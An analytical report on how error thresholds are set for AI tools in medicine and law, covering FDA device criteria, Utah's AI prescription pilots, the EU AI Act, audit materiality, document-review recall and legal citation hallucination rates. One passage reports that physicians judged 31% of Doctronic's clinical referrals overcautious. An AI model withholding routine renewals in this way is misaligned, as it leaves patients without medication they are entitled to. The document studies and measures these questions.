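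Basing criteria on earlier devices could also let standards slip. Shrestha's rule of thumb is to take the sensitivity of the earlier device (the predicate), subtract 10 percentage points and round to the nearest 5. A predicate with 92% sensitivity would give a criterion of 80%. If the new device only just met that and became the next predicate, the following criterion would be 70%. Non-inferiority margins can compound in the same way. The devices in Shrestha's data beat their sensitivity criteria by a median of 11 points, so there is little sign of such a slide. But the rule itself doesn't prevent one. That depends on developers wanting to sell a good product and the FDA being willing to object.

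Varian's AI Contouring, radiotherapy software that the FDA cleared in July 2026, followed the same approach, with an earlier product as its benchmark. This is a reasonable test of whether a hospital could replace one product with the other, but it does not establish how large an error in an outline can be before the radiation harms a patient.

### The first autonomous eye test

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first AI system to diagnose diabetic retinopathy (retinal damage caused by diabetes) without a specialist reading the images. Staff in a primary care clinic photograph the patient's eyes. If the software detects more than mild disease, it advises referral to an eye specialist. Otherwise it advises another test in 12 months.

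Before the trial, the developer set targets of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity. A specialist reading centre set the reference standard by grading wider and more detailed images than the software analysed. Among 819 participants, sensitivity was 87.2% and specificity was 90.7%. Both exceeded the targets, but the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity extended down to 81.8%, so the true sensitivity could have been below 85%.

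The trial's published report describes sensitivity as a matter of patient safety, because the system's main job is to find people who need further care. It also cites studies in which ophthalmologists who examined patients' eyes directly found only 33% to 73% of cases, measured against a comparable standard. The first reason suggests an outcome-based limit and the second a state-of-the-art one, but neither explains why the target was 85% instead of 80% or 90%.

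Suppose 100 out of 1,000 people with diabetes have more than mild retinopathy. A system that exactly met both targets would miss 15 of them and refer about 158 people unnecessarily. The 15 would be due for another test a year later, and retinopathy usually develops slowly, so this miss rate is easier to defend than the same rate for heart attacks. It is harder to defend if the software misses the same eyes every year, or if patients who have been told they are fine don't come back.

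### Software that needs no threshold

Developers don't have to show the FDA any accuracy figure for decision support software that falls outside US device rules because a professional can review the basis for its advice. In January 2026, the FDA relaxed an earlier position by stating in guidance that it does not intend to enforce device rules against software that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

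The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how their software works, what data it relies on and how they validated it, but it doesn't set an error threshold. This approach assumes that professionals will use the information to catch the AI's mistakes. The guidance doesn't require anyone to measure how many errors they catch, even though the earlier calculation showed that an AI's allowable error rate halves if doctors accept 80% of its errors instead of 40%.

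A good argument for the exemption is that doctors already consult textbooks and colleagues without knowing their error rates, and that the FDA could not review every program that summarises a guideline. But a hospital that buys exempt software can't assume that a regulator has checked its accuracy.

### The European Union's AI Act

The EU's AI Act classes AI in a medical device as high-risk if an outside body has to assess the device before sale. Article 9 requires developers to reduce risks until the remaining risk, both from each hazard and overall, is "judged to be acceptable". Article 15 requires an "appropriate level of accuracy" throughout the system's life.

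The Act gives no figure for either. It requires developers to test a system against measures and probability thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit its purpose, and to state its accuracy in the instructions for use. It doesn't specify how to set those thresholds. The wording about acceptable risk is closest to the outcome-based model, but a developer could still argue that its system's accuracy was appropriate by pointing to the performance of competing products.

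The EU AI Act sets no numerical accuracy thresholds, which is sensible for a law that covers everything from surgical robots to software for sorting job applications. A sensitivity of 95% might be too strict for one device and dangerously low for another. The Act requires the European Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks, and technical standards could supply figures for particular uses. Until they do, developers and the bodies that assess their systems have to decide case by case what performance is acceptable.

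The Act's bans on certain uses of AI have applied since February 2025, and its rules for general-purpose models since August 2025. Its high-risk requirements do not yet bind the makers of medical AI. As adopted, the Act would apply them to medical devices from 2 August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, to 2 August 2028 at the latest.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah has gone further than most governments in letting AI act alone. Its regulatory sandbox temporarily waives certain rules so that companies can test products on real customers. Since January 2026, the company Doctronic has used the sandbox to let its AI renew prescriptions for 191 common drugs. The patient proves their identity, photographs the pill bottle or label, and answers questions about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health. The AI can't start a new drug, change a dose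 or renew a controlled substance.

The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, sets out three phases of physician review. For the first 250 patients, a physician reviews each prescription renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000, physicians review every decision retrospectively. After that, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month.

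The Utah Department of Commerce describes the sandbox as a controlled 12-month test meant to produce data on AI's effects before the state makes policy. In its proposal, Doctronic adds that doctors are scarce in rural Utah and that patients who can't get a refill may stop taking their medicine. The proposal's main evidence of accuracy comes from a task other than refilling prescriptions. Researchers, including Doctronic's founders, compared the AI with clinicians in 500 urgent-care visits and found that their treatment plans matched in 99.2% of cases and their leading diagnoses in 81%.

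The agreement lists what the company must measure, including how often physicians agree with the AI and how often patients or pharmacists ask for a human, but it sets no pass mark for any of these measures. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) says the AI must show consistent safety before the pilot moves to the next phase, and that the state can change or cancel the pilot if it doesn't meet safety benchmarks. Without a published figure, outsiders can't tell what result would count as a failure.

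The state has ample power to stop the pilot. Either side may end the agreement at any time, for any reason. If Doctronic fails to meet its obligations and can't produce an adequate plan to fix this, the agreement becomes void. *Regulatory mitigation agreements*, a section of the Utah Code on FindLaw, also lets the state remove a company immediately for breaking the law or its agreement. None of these provisions is a numerical stopping rule, such as "pause after three serious errors".

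The sandbox's general procedures call for more precision. In *Regulatory Relief for AI-in-Healthcare Products*, a list of questions for applicants, the office asks them to propose the results that would justify each new phase and a procedure for moving back a phase if performance declines. The developer therefore proposes the threshold, as it does with the FDA. *Regulatory Relief Process* states that the office expects companies to publish the results that led to each change of phase.

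### What the first results show

Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports results from the pilot's first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the first physician to review these recommendations agreed with 91% of them. For the rest, the first physician wanted more information, and a second physician reviewed the case. The first or second physician approved 97% of the recommended renewals.

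The 97% figure the company has used in public is generous. Of every 100 recommended renewals, the first physician accepted 91 and questioned 9. The second accepted about 6 of those 9, which left 3 that neither would approve as they stood. If a second physician had also checked the 91, they would probably have questioned some. A request for more information doesn't mean the renewal would have hurt anyone. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status report at about three months, rated the disputed cases the office had received as minor-to-moderate risk at most. No one had reported a serious safety incident by then.

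Utah's main standard is a comparison between how often the AI disagrees with human reviewers and a measured rate of disagreement between doctors, which the state expects companies to make. Slides for the state medical board, in the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, report that reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. This variation-based approach has the weakness described earlier, that a limit based on expert disagreement is not necessarily connected to harm. The physicians also judged each renewal on the information that the AI had gathered. If the AI failed to ask about a new symptom, the physician might agree with a wrong decision because neither had that information.

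In a letter to the chair of the medical board, the American College of Physicians raised the related objection that agreement rates alone don't show that a tool is safe to use independently. It added that a refill request can be a chance to notice that a patient's condition is getting worse. In April 2026, 11 of the board's 14 members called on the state to suspend the pilot. The state refused, because a physician was still reviewing every renewal. According to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

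The AI was also sometimes too cautious. When it referred a prescription renewal to a physician for clinical reasons instead of approving it, the physician considered this overcautious 31% of the time. Such errors matter if they leave a patient without blood pressure tablets for a week. Doctronic says it can tune the system to approve more renewals. That may well help patients, but the earlier agreement rate would then describe a more cautious system than the one in use.

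### Nolla Health's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah approved a second pilot, in which an AI from Nolla Health issues new prescriptions for acne. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes three stages of physician review. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, reviews decisions afterward until the 500th patient, and then checks a weekly sample. The AI can choose only from a short list of topical treatments.

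The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) runs for 12 months from the launch and requires Nolla to follow the safety protocol in its proposal. It also forbids the company from using its terms of service to escape liability for harm from the AI's advice. This ban gives Nolla a financial reason to avoid errors even where no one has set a limit on them.

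Nolla's stages are smaller than Doctronic's. This is defensible if a poor choice of acne cream usually causes nothing worse than sore skin, since a wrongly renewed blood thinner can cause a fatal bleed. If the state reasoned this way, it was following the outcome-based model's logic without doing the calculations.

### What a clean record would establish

The 3/n rule shows how much each stage could prove if physicians found no errors at all:

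| Patients reviewed without an error | Stage | Highest error rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | Nolla, before prescriptions go out | About 3% |
| 250 | Doctronic, before renewals go out | About 1.2% |
| 500 | Nolla, end of second stage | About 0.6% |
| 1,250 | Doctronic, end of second phase | About 0.24% |

Nolla's AI could therefore start prescribing without prior approval after 100 error-free cases, even if its true error rate were as high as 3%. Even the later stages could miss rare but serious errors. If an AI makes a serious error in one of every 1,000 patients on average, there is a 61% chance that it will make none in the first 500 and a 29% chance that it will make none in the first 1,250.

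These bounds also apply to the average error rate across all patients. Suppose one acne treatment is unsuitable during pregnancy and 2% of Nolla's patients are pregnant. The first 500 patients would include about 10 pregnant women, and finding no errors among those 10 would be compatible with an error rate of 26% for pregnant patients.

Doctronic's list of drugs raises the same problem. If 250 patients each renewed one drug, the first phase would cover each of the 191 drugs only 1.3 times on average. The AI might pass mostly by renewing vitamin D and antihistamines, then renew apixaban, a blood thinner, with little evidence that it could do so safely. The agreement refers to the first 250 patients, but Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a law firm's summary, says the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. The second version is much safer because the list has at least nine classes,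 so physicians would check at least 2,250 renewals in advance, and each class would have its own upper bound of 1.2%.

The strength of the evidence from the last phase depends on how many people use the service. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026), a blog post that draws on company data obtained by local journalists, reports 2,317 requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. The total averages about 257 requests a month, so a 10% sample would contain about 26. If all 26 were correct, the true error rate that month could still be as high as 11%. Combining results from several months would give stronger evidence, provided the software stayed the same.

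Utah could improve the design by choosing the error limit first and using it to calculate the size of each stage. If the state decided that harmful renewals of blood thinners must stay below 0.5%, it would need about 600 renewals without a harmful error before physicians stopped checking them in advance. For acne creams it might accept 3%, and then 100 patients would be enough.

The state could easily add a stopping rule. If the limit on serious errors were 1%, it might pause a pilot at the third serious error in the first 100 patients. An AI with a true rate of 1% would have an 8% chance of triggering the pause, and one with a rate of 5% would have an 88% chance. The state would have to accept some false alarms, but the company and the public would know in advance what counted as failure.

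### What hospitals ask of vendors

A hospital can set a stricter threshold than the regulator, but the main professional guide doesn't provide one. The American Medical Association developed the guide with physicians from a group of 21 specialty societies and associations, and updated it in February 2026. In the guide, the association advises buyers to examine a tool's purpose, the data behind it, its risks, its performance, and its fit with the clinic's work. It also advises them to ask which reference standard the developer used, whether the developer tested the tool on current patients, and how the tool compares with existing care. It treats a single headline accuracy figure as a warning sign.

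The guide says that it does not define appropriate risk-taking in any given setting, but helps physicians gather the information to decide what makes sense for their own practice. This is defensible because the right limit depends on local patients and on what happens after an error. For emergency triage, the guide recommends emphasizing sensitivity and says that more false alarms may be acceptable in return. This reasoning is based on outcomes, but the guide does not specify how many more false alarms are acceptable for each missed emergency avoided.

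A vendor might report a sensitivity of 88% in a well-designed study of similar patients, but a hospital with no minimum standard wouldn't know whether that was high enough to justify buying the product. The hospital could solve this by writing down the lowest sensitivity and specificity it will accept before it sees any vendor's results. If it waits until afterwards, it may be tempted to choose limits that its preferred product already meets.

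The guide also warns buyers not to read too much into FDA clearance, since the usual route doesn't always require clinical testing. The FDA reviews criteria that the developer chose for the product in general, while the medical association leaves the local criteria to physicians, many of whom lack both the time and the data to calculate them.

### Convention and experience

Laboratory medicine does not always set thresholds more rigorously than medical AI does. The UK set its targets for rapid COVID-19 tests by consensus rather than by calculating harm. The minimums were 80% sensitivity and 95% specificity. The share of positive results that were correct depended heavily on how common the infection was. If 100 of 10,000 people were infected, a test that just met the minimums would detect 80 of them and give 495 false positives, so only 14% of positive results would be correct. At the preferred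 levels of 95% sensitivity and 99% specificity, 49% would be correct.

The minimum sensitivity for the viral swab test is 80%, the same as the median FDA criterion for AI devices, although the test has little in common with software that reads scans. US laboratories also usually need a score of 80% to pass a round of proficiency testing. The recurrence of the same figure suggests that people often choose 80% because it sounds like a reasonable minimum.

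A conventional figure can still be useful. Early in a pandemic, nobody could have calculated how many infections a missed case would cause, but manufacturers still needed a target. A published figure also gives critics a specific number to challenge.

A staged release can measure quantities that an advance calculation would have to assume. For prescription renewals, these include how often patients leave out a symptom, how often pharmacists notice a mistake, and how many people would otherwise run out of medicine. The Center for Data Innovation's *Utah Shows How States Should Regulate AI in Healthcare* (2026) defends the sandbox on these grounds, arguing that the state can learn exactly where the tool improves care and where it needs safeguards. According to the state's slides, the pilot has already led Utah to remove one drug from the list, strengthen the requirements on health records,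 and arrange for outsiders to validate the company's data.

A pilot can measure how often an AI makes errors, but someone still has to decide how much error is acceptable. If Utah finds that 1% of renewals are inappropriate, the decision about whether that is too many will be more credible if the state has published its limit beforehand.

| Case | Figure | Who set it | Reason on record | Milan model |
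|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA-reviewed AI devices | Median of 80% for sensitivity and for specificity | Developers, with FDA review | Special controls, similar devices, published results or expert opinion | Mainly state of the art |
| AI Contouring, 2026 | No worse than earlier software | Varian, with FDA review | Equivalence to products already on sale | State of the art |
| IDx-DR, 2018 | Sensitivity 85%, specificity 82.5% | Developer, with FDA review | Missed disease is a safety risk; doctors miss many cases | Elements of outcome-based and state of the art |
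| US decision support outside device rules | None | Nobody | A professional can review the basis for the advice | None |
| EU AI Act | None; risk must be "acceptable" and accuracy "appropriate" | Left to developers and the bodies that assess them | Accuracy should suit the intended purpose | None specified |
| Doctronic renewals | Review of 250 patients in advance and 1,000 afterwards, then 5–10% a month; no pass mark | Company proposed, Utah agreed | To gather evidence under supervision | Partly variation-based, through disagreement between doctors |
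| Nolla acne prescriptions | Approval for 100 patients, later review to the 500th, then weekly samples | Company proposed, Utah agreed | To test the AI under supervision | None for the stage sizes |
| American Medical Association guide | None | Left to physicians | Acceptable risk depends on the practice | None, though it asks for a comparison with current care |
| UK COVID-19 test profile | Sensitivity 80%, specificity 95%; preferably 95% and 99% | UK medicines regulator | Consensus of manufacturers, professionals and regulators | None clearly; expert opinion |

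## Tolerances in law and auditing

A legal argument has no true value that an analyser could measure, and lawyers' work has no biological variation to compare errors with. But auditors have used numerical limits on error for decades, and US lawyers who search large document collections for lawsuits have done so for more than ten years. Legal research and drafting, where AI errors have attracted the most attention, have almost no such limits.

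### Materiality in auditing

An auditor gives an opinion on whether a company's accounts are free of material misstatement. Under international auditing standards, an error is material if it could reasonably be expected to influence the economic decisions of people who use the accounts. The US Supreme Court adopted a similar test in 1976, based on what a reasonable investor would consider important. The auditor therefore has to be reasonably sure that any remaining errors don't add up to a material amount, but doesn't have to find every error.

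To set materiality, auditors often start from about 5% of pre-tax profit, which would be $1 million for a company with a profit of $20 million. They then work to a lower figure, perhaps $750,000, because small errors they haven't found could add up. Tolerable misstatement is the largest error they will accept in one part of the accounts that they test by sampling. For $10 million owed by customers, it might be $500,000.

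The tolerance determines the size of the sample. If the auditors expect no errors and accept a 5% risk of missing a misstatement as large as the limit, a common formula is

sample size = 3 × recorded value / tolerable misstatement

In this case, that gives 60 items. The 3 has the same origin as the 3 in the 3/n rule for testing AI tools. The auditors sample dollars instead of customers, so a debt of $100,000 is 100 times as likely to be examined as one of $1,000.

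Materiality comes closer to an outcome-based limit than anything else in law or auditing, because it depends on whether an error would change a reader's decision. The 5% is only a rule of thumb, like the factor of one half in laboratory limits. In 1999, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission warned companies and auditors not to rely on a percentage alone. A $300,000 error is below every limit in this example, but it could still be material if it let the company appear to meet a profit forecast it had missed.

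### The tolerable rate of deviation

Auditors also test whether a company follows its own controls, such as a rule that a manager must approve every large payment. The tolerable rate of deviation is the highest rate of violations at which they would still rely on the control. They set it lower if they plan to rely on the control more.

Sampling tables from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants show how many items to test. These figures apply when the auditors accept a 5% risk of relying on a control that is really at the limit:

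| Tolerable rate | Sample size if no deviations are allowed | Sample size if one is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 149 | 236 |
| 3% | 99 | 157 |
| 5% | 59 | 93 |
| 10% | 29 | 46 |

Suppose the tolerable rate is 5% and the auditors expect about 1% of payments to lack approval. According to the table, they should test 93 payments and allow one deviation. If they find two, the observed rate is only 2.2%, but the true rate could be as high as 6.6%, so they can't rely on the control as planned. They would usually then check more of the payments themselves. Similarly, if an AI tool narrowly fails its test, a hospital could add human review instead of rejecting the tool.

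An unapproved payment may still be correct, so a deviation isn't necessarily a misstatement. The tolerable rate is therefore only indirectly based on outcomes.

### AI tools in audits

Audit regulators have not applied these tolerances to auditors' own AI tools, and neither the US nor the UK regulator has set a maximum error rate for them. The US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board amended its standards to cover software that analyses electronic data, effective for financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. Auditors who use such software must check that the data are reliable and investigate the items the software flags. In June 2025 the UK's Financial Reporting Council published guidance on AI in audits and a review of the six largest firms. The review found that the firms approved tools before use but did not formally monitor how the tools affected audit quality.

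Auditors could derive an allowable error specification from tolerable misstatement. Suppose an AI tool reads 50,000 invoices and gets the amount wrong on 2% of them, by $200 on average. If every error is in the same direction, the total is $200,000, which is within a tolerable misstatement of $500,000. The tool could misread up to 5% of invoices before reaching that limit. If the errors are equally likely to be too high or too low, they mostly cancel out, and the net error is typically only about $6,000. Bias therefore matters much more than scatter here, whereas in a blood test either can harm an individual patient.

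### Recall in document review

In a US lawsuit, each side can require the other to hand over relevant documents. A company may have to search hundreds of thousands of emails, so lawyers often use technology-assisted review (TAR), in which software learns from documents people have labelled, then ranks the rest by likely relevance. Recall is the share of relevant documents the review finds, calculated like a medical test's sensitivity.

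The parties usually negotiate the recall target. In *Lawson v. Spirit Aerosystems, Inc.* (2020), in the federal district court in Kansas, a former chief executive sued the company over his retirement pay. Spirit planned to stop its review of 322,000 documents at 65% recall. Lawson replied that 75% to 85% was more typical. Spirit agreed to 80% and eventually reached 85%.

Lawson then asked for about 800 more documents that reviewers had provisionally marked as relevant. Spirit had already spent about $600,000 on the review and estimated that checking and producing the rest would cost over $30,000, or at least $38 for each relevant document. The court asked Lawson whether he would pay, and he refused. The court then denied his request because Spirit had made a reasonable search and Lawson had had a fair opportunity to obtain the evidence.

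The court was applying proportionality. Under the federal rules, judges weigh the importance of the issues, the money at stake, each side's resources and access to information, how much the documents would help, and whether the burden outweighs the likely benefit. This resembles a net benefit calculation but does not use a formula. A recall of 80% may be enough in a dispute over one person's retirement pay but too low in a case about a dangerous drug.

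Judges also compare technology-assisted review (TAR) with existing methods. The Sedona Conference's *TAR Case Law Primer, Second Edition* (2023) describes two influential New York decisions. In *Rio Tinto* (2015), the court held that TAR should not have to meet a higher standard than keyword searches or human review, because that would discourage parties from using it. In *Hyles* (2016), the court required a reasonable and proportional search, not a perfect one. The standard for document review therefore combines a minimum set by the state of the art with a rough judgement, based on outcomes, about whether further searching is worth its cost.

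A recall target suits ordinary commercial disputes, but recall counts every relevant document equally, so a review that finds 85% of them may miss the one email that would decide the case.

Another common measure is elusion, the share of discarded documents that are relevant. eDiscovery Today's *Comprehensive ESI Protocol Includes Hyperlinked Files, Generative AI and More* (2026) describes an order in a California case, *James v. Cerebras*, that sets a maximum elusion rate of 3% and requires a 95% confidence level when sampling the discarded documents. A party that samples 99 discarded documents, the auditors' figure, and finds none relevant can be 95% sure that elusion is below 3%.

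A limit on elusion doesn't guarantee high recall. Suppose 5,000 of 100,000 documents are relevant and the software discards 90,000. At 3% elusion, it has discarded 2,700 relevant documents, so recall is only 46%. If instead 30,000 documents are relevant and the software discards 65,000, the same elusion rate gives a recall of about 93%. Parties should therefore set a limit on recall as well, especially when relevant documents are rare.

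### Generative AI in document review

Courts have begun to treat generative AI as another form of technology-assisted review (TAR). In *Schulte v. LinkedIn*, decided in California on 30 June 2026, the plaintiffs challenged LinkedIn's use of Relativity aiR, a generative AI review tool. Arnold & Porter's *Court Declines to Give Generative AI Review Special Scrutiny* (2026) explains that the court applied the parties' existing TAR agreement and gave no sign that generative AI needed a stricter standard. According to DLA Piper (2026), the decision indicates that a party needn't disclose detailed performance figures unless its opponent shows a specific deficiency in the documents it produced.

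That condition is hard to meet, because the opponent can't see the documents that the software left out. Two days later, another judge in the same district ordered a company to hand over a sample of documents marked irrelevant. The legal software vendor DISCO identifies the case as *FTC v. Uber*, which involved older TAR software. The parties in that case had no disclosure agreement, and the Federal Trade Commission had made a specific challenge to the tool's results. Agreeing before the review starts on a recall target and how to check it would avoid both disputes.

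### Evidence review by public defenders

Public defenders, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, have a similar search problem but much less money. For *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*, Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 current and former public defence workers. Sixteen were eager to use AI to make sense of evidence such as police reports, jail calls and body-camera footage. One described receiving 12 hours of video, about 10 of which had nothing to do with the crime. All of them insisted that a person must verify the AI's output.

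The interviewees didn't give numerical limits. Cheong and colleagues argue for asking which errors defenders can tolerate in which circumstances, since both people and AI make mistakes. They point out that a lawyer might check the citations in a motion in two hours, but verifying that an AI had correctly flagged events in 200 hours of video would take far longer. If the AI misses decisive evidence in its first pass, the defender may never find it.

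Suppose a defender has 200 hours of footage and time to watch 20. If an AI picks out 20 hours that contain 80% of the important moments, it will probably do much better than the defender would alone. But sampling can't show that the remaining 180 hours are safe to ignore. Suppose the defender found time to watch another 25 hours, and spent it on 300 random five-minute segments from those 180 hours. Even if none of them contained anything important, the unwatched footage could still include about 20 important segments, any of which might support an alibi.

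The error limit for a tool that helps defenders review recordings should be based on outcomes, and the tool should be judged against what the defender would otherwise have time to watch. A tool with 80% recall could then be acceptable for choosing which recordings to watch first, but not for ruling any out. The proportionality argument from commercial cases is weaker here because the person harmed by a missed recording may go to prison.

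### Measured error rates in legal research

In legal research, the result again depends on the unit. Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, tested eight systems that search legal texts and then use a language model to write an answer. The 317 questions covered the EU's data protection law in English and a national civil code in French. The researchers split each answer into separate claims and counted those that the reference material contradicted or didn't support. These are three of the results for data protection law:

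| Language model and search method | Claims per answer | Faulty claims | Answers with at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, keyword search | 17.9 | 1.5% | 20.1% |
| Mixtral-8x7B, search by meaning | 6.0 | 4.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 8B, search by meaning | 9.2 | 9.5% | 48.3% |

GPT-5 made a third as many errors per claim as Mixtral, but its answers were three times as long, so almost the same share of them contained an error. That share, shown in the last column, is the figure that matters to a lawyer who relies on a whole answer.

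Across all eight systems and both sets of questions, between 8% and 48% of answers contained a faulty claim. This count includes unsupported claims, some of which may be true. The 8% is less reassuring than it looks because the study's strict measure, which counts only contradicted claims, gives 16.6% for the same system and questions. The narrower measure can't give a higher figure if both use the same reference material, so they presumably use different material. The researchers built these systems themselves, and several of the models are old, so the results don't give an error rate for current commercial products.

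Commercial tools have had high error rates too. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that Lexis+ AI answered 65% of the test questions accurately and Westlaw's tool 42%. Those tests date from 2024, however, and LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* cautions that the products have since changed.

*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) tested eight generations of ChatGPT on the same 92 requests to draft legal documents and checked more than 8,000 case citations. A citation counted as false if the case didn't exist or its name didn't match its reference number. The share of false citations fell from about 25% with early models to 1.23% with a 2024 version of GPT-4o, then rose to 6.57% with GPT-5.1, from late 2025. Newer models also cited more cases per document, including more lesser-known ones, which are harder to check.

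If errors are independent, a brief with 20 citations has a 22% chance of containing at least one false citation at the lowest rate and a 74% chance at GPT-5.1's rate. For 99% of such briefs to have no false citations, the false-citation rate would have to be about 0.05%, or one in 2,000.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that a real citation is still an error if the case doesn't support the claim in the relevant jurisdiction, at the relevant date or at that stage of the proceedings. One public defender told Cheong and colleagues that the AI tools from Westlaw and LexisNexis often cited real cases for principles the cases did not contain.

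AI can help check citations, but not yet well enough to replace a person. Liu and colleagues planted errors in extracts from real briefs and added false case summaries written by AI. A GPT-5 system with access to legal databases found 84% of the errors, but its overall score implies that only about 41% of its alerts were correct. It found only 53% of wrong page references. About a quarter of the citations in the test were false, so a smaller share of its alerts would be correct in a more accurate brief.

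### How courts treat fabricated citations

Courts have in effect set a limit of zero for fabricated citations in filed documents. The lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a public database, *AI Hallucination Cases*, which mainly counts decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material. It listed 2,184 cases by 10 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States (Vaquill AI, 2026). An error rate can't be calculated from the database, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings were correct or how many false citations went unnoticed.

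Penalties vary widely. A Delaware judge found that three lawyers had broken professional rules but fined only two of them, $3,000 each. The third had received the document at the last minute and took responsibility anyway (Law360, *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared*). A New York judge ended a case over false citations and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them (Law360, *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K*). In June 2026, a judge removed lawyers on both sides of a case over their use of AI (Amir, 2026, *'This case presents the Court with an unusual scenario'*).

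A limit of zero false citations is workable in legal filings because it applies to the filed document, and a lawyer can look up every citation in it. For most AI uses, a limit of zero is impossible to verify. Suppose a tool invents 6.57% of its citations and a careful lawyer overlooks 1% of the false ones. Then about 1.3% of 20-citation briefs would still contain a false citation. The share would be far higher if the lawyer accepted most of the tool's citations without checking, as people often do with AI advice.

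### Why a brief and a memo need different limits

In *From Process to Evidence*, Williams (2026) argues that lawyers have a duty to use AI appropriately but lack the evidence to do so. Williams, who works for a New York appeals court, studied the state's court rules, bar association reports and training materials. In March 2026 New York's courts adopted a policy with a model rule that individual judges can apply. The rule requires people who use AI to understand a tool's limitations, review their filings carefully and make sure they contain no fabricated material. The American Bar Association allows lawyers to check less if earlier testing gives them a reasonable basis for relying on a tool. But nobody has published the error rates that would show how much checking each task needs.

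Institutions have instead turned to training, written policies and human review. In a 2026 Mississippi case, a law firm's policy required independent verification of AI output, but one of its lawyers still filed invented material. Williams wants researchers to measure how often each tool fails at each legal task, how serious the failures are and how likely people are to catch them. Users could then set a separate threshold for each task, though the paper leaves open how they should choose it.

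One of its examples is that an exploratory research memo can tolerate more fabricated citations than a filed brief. A lawyer reading the memo for leads loses a few minutes if one of 20 cases does not exist. In a brief, the same mistake misleads the judge, costs the other side money and may lead to a penalty or the loss of the case.

Omissions partly reverse the comparison. A lawyer who relies on a memo may drop a good argument because the AI missed the case that supported it, and Williams points out that the lawyer could discover the gap only by redoing the research. A firm could therefore allow 5% of a memo's citations to be false but require the tool to find 95% of the important cases. It could test the tool by rerunning research from old matters where its lawyers already know the important cases. It would also need to apply the stricter limit on false citations as soon as anyone copied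 a passage from the memo into a brief.

A firm can base both limits for citations on outcomes, because it can estimate what each kind of error costs and determine whether a cited case exists, without having to predict who will win.

Williams considers document review measurable because it covers a fixed set of documents, people can label a sample at reasonable cost, and the standard is itself a rate. Williams thinks the usual statistics don't apply to a generated document because it is unique. This seems too strong. Auditors sample invoices even though each one is unique, and Liu and colleagues estimated a citation error rate from thousands of different citations. Such a rate can help a firm choose a tool, but lawyers still have to check each brief because the rate can't show whether that particular brief contains an error.

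### When the right answer is disputed

An error limit is harder to set for legal analysis than for citations. A court usually decides a case once, so nobody can find out whether the client would have won with a better argument. Good arguments can lose to poor ones. Judges also disagree about the correct result, and a higher court may reverse the decision. A limit based on case outcomes would therefore be mostly guesswork.

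In law, a limit based on variation would have to use disagreement between lawyers, so it would be loosest on the hardest questions, as in medicine. It would also treat deliberate differences in strategy as natural variation.

Vals AI's *VLAIR*, published in October 2025, compared four AI products with lawyers working without generative AI on 200 US legal research questions. Law firms supplied the questions and model answers, and lawyers and law librarians graded the responses without knowing their source. The AI products scored 78% to 81% for accuracy. Alexi, one of the vendors, reports that the lawyers scored 71%.

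The comparison has limits. Vendors could withdraw before publication, some that had signed up for legal research did not take part, and at least one participant is a Vals AI customer. The lawyers also wrote shorter answers, which may have lost marks for leaving out points in the reference answer.

But the lawyers gave fewer answers that scored zero. A firm that required an AI only to match its lawyers' average score could therefore get more completely wrong answers than before, unless it set a separate limit on those.
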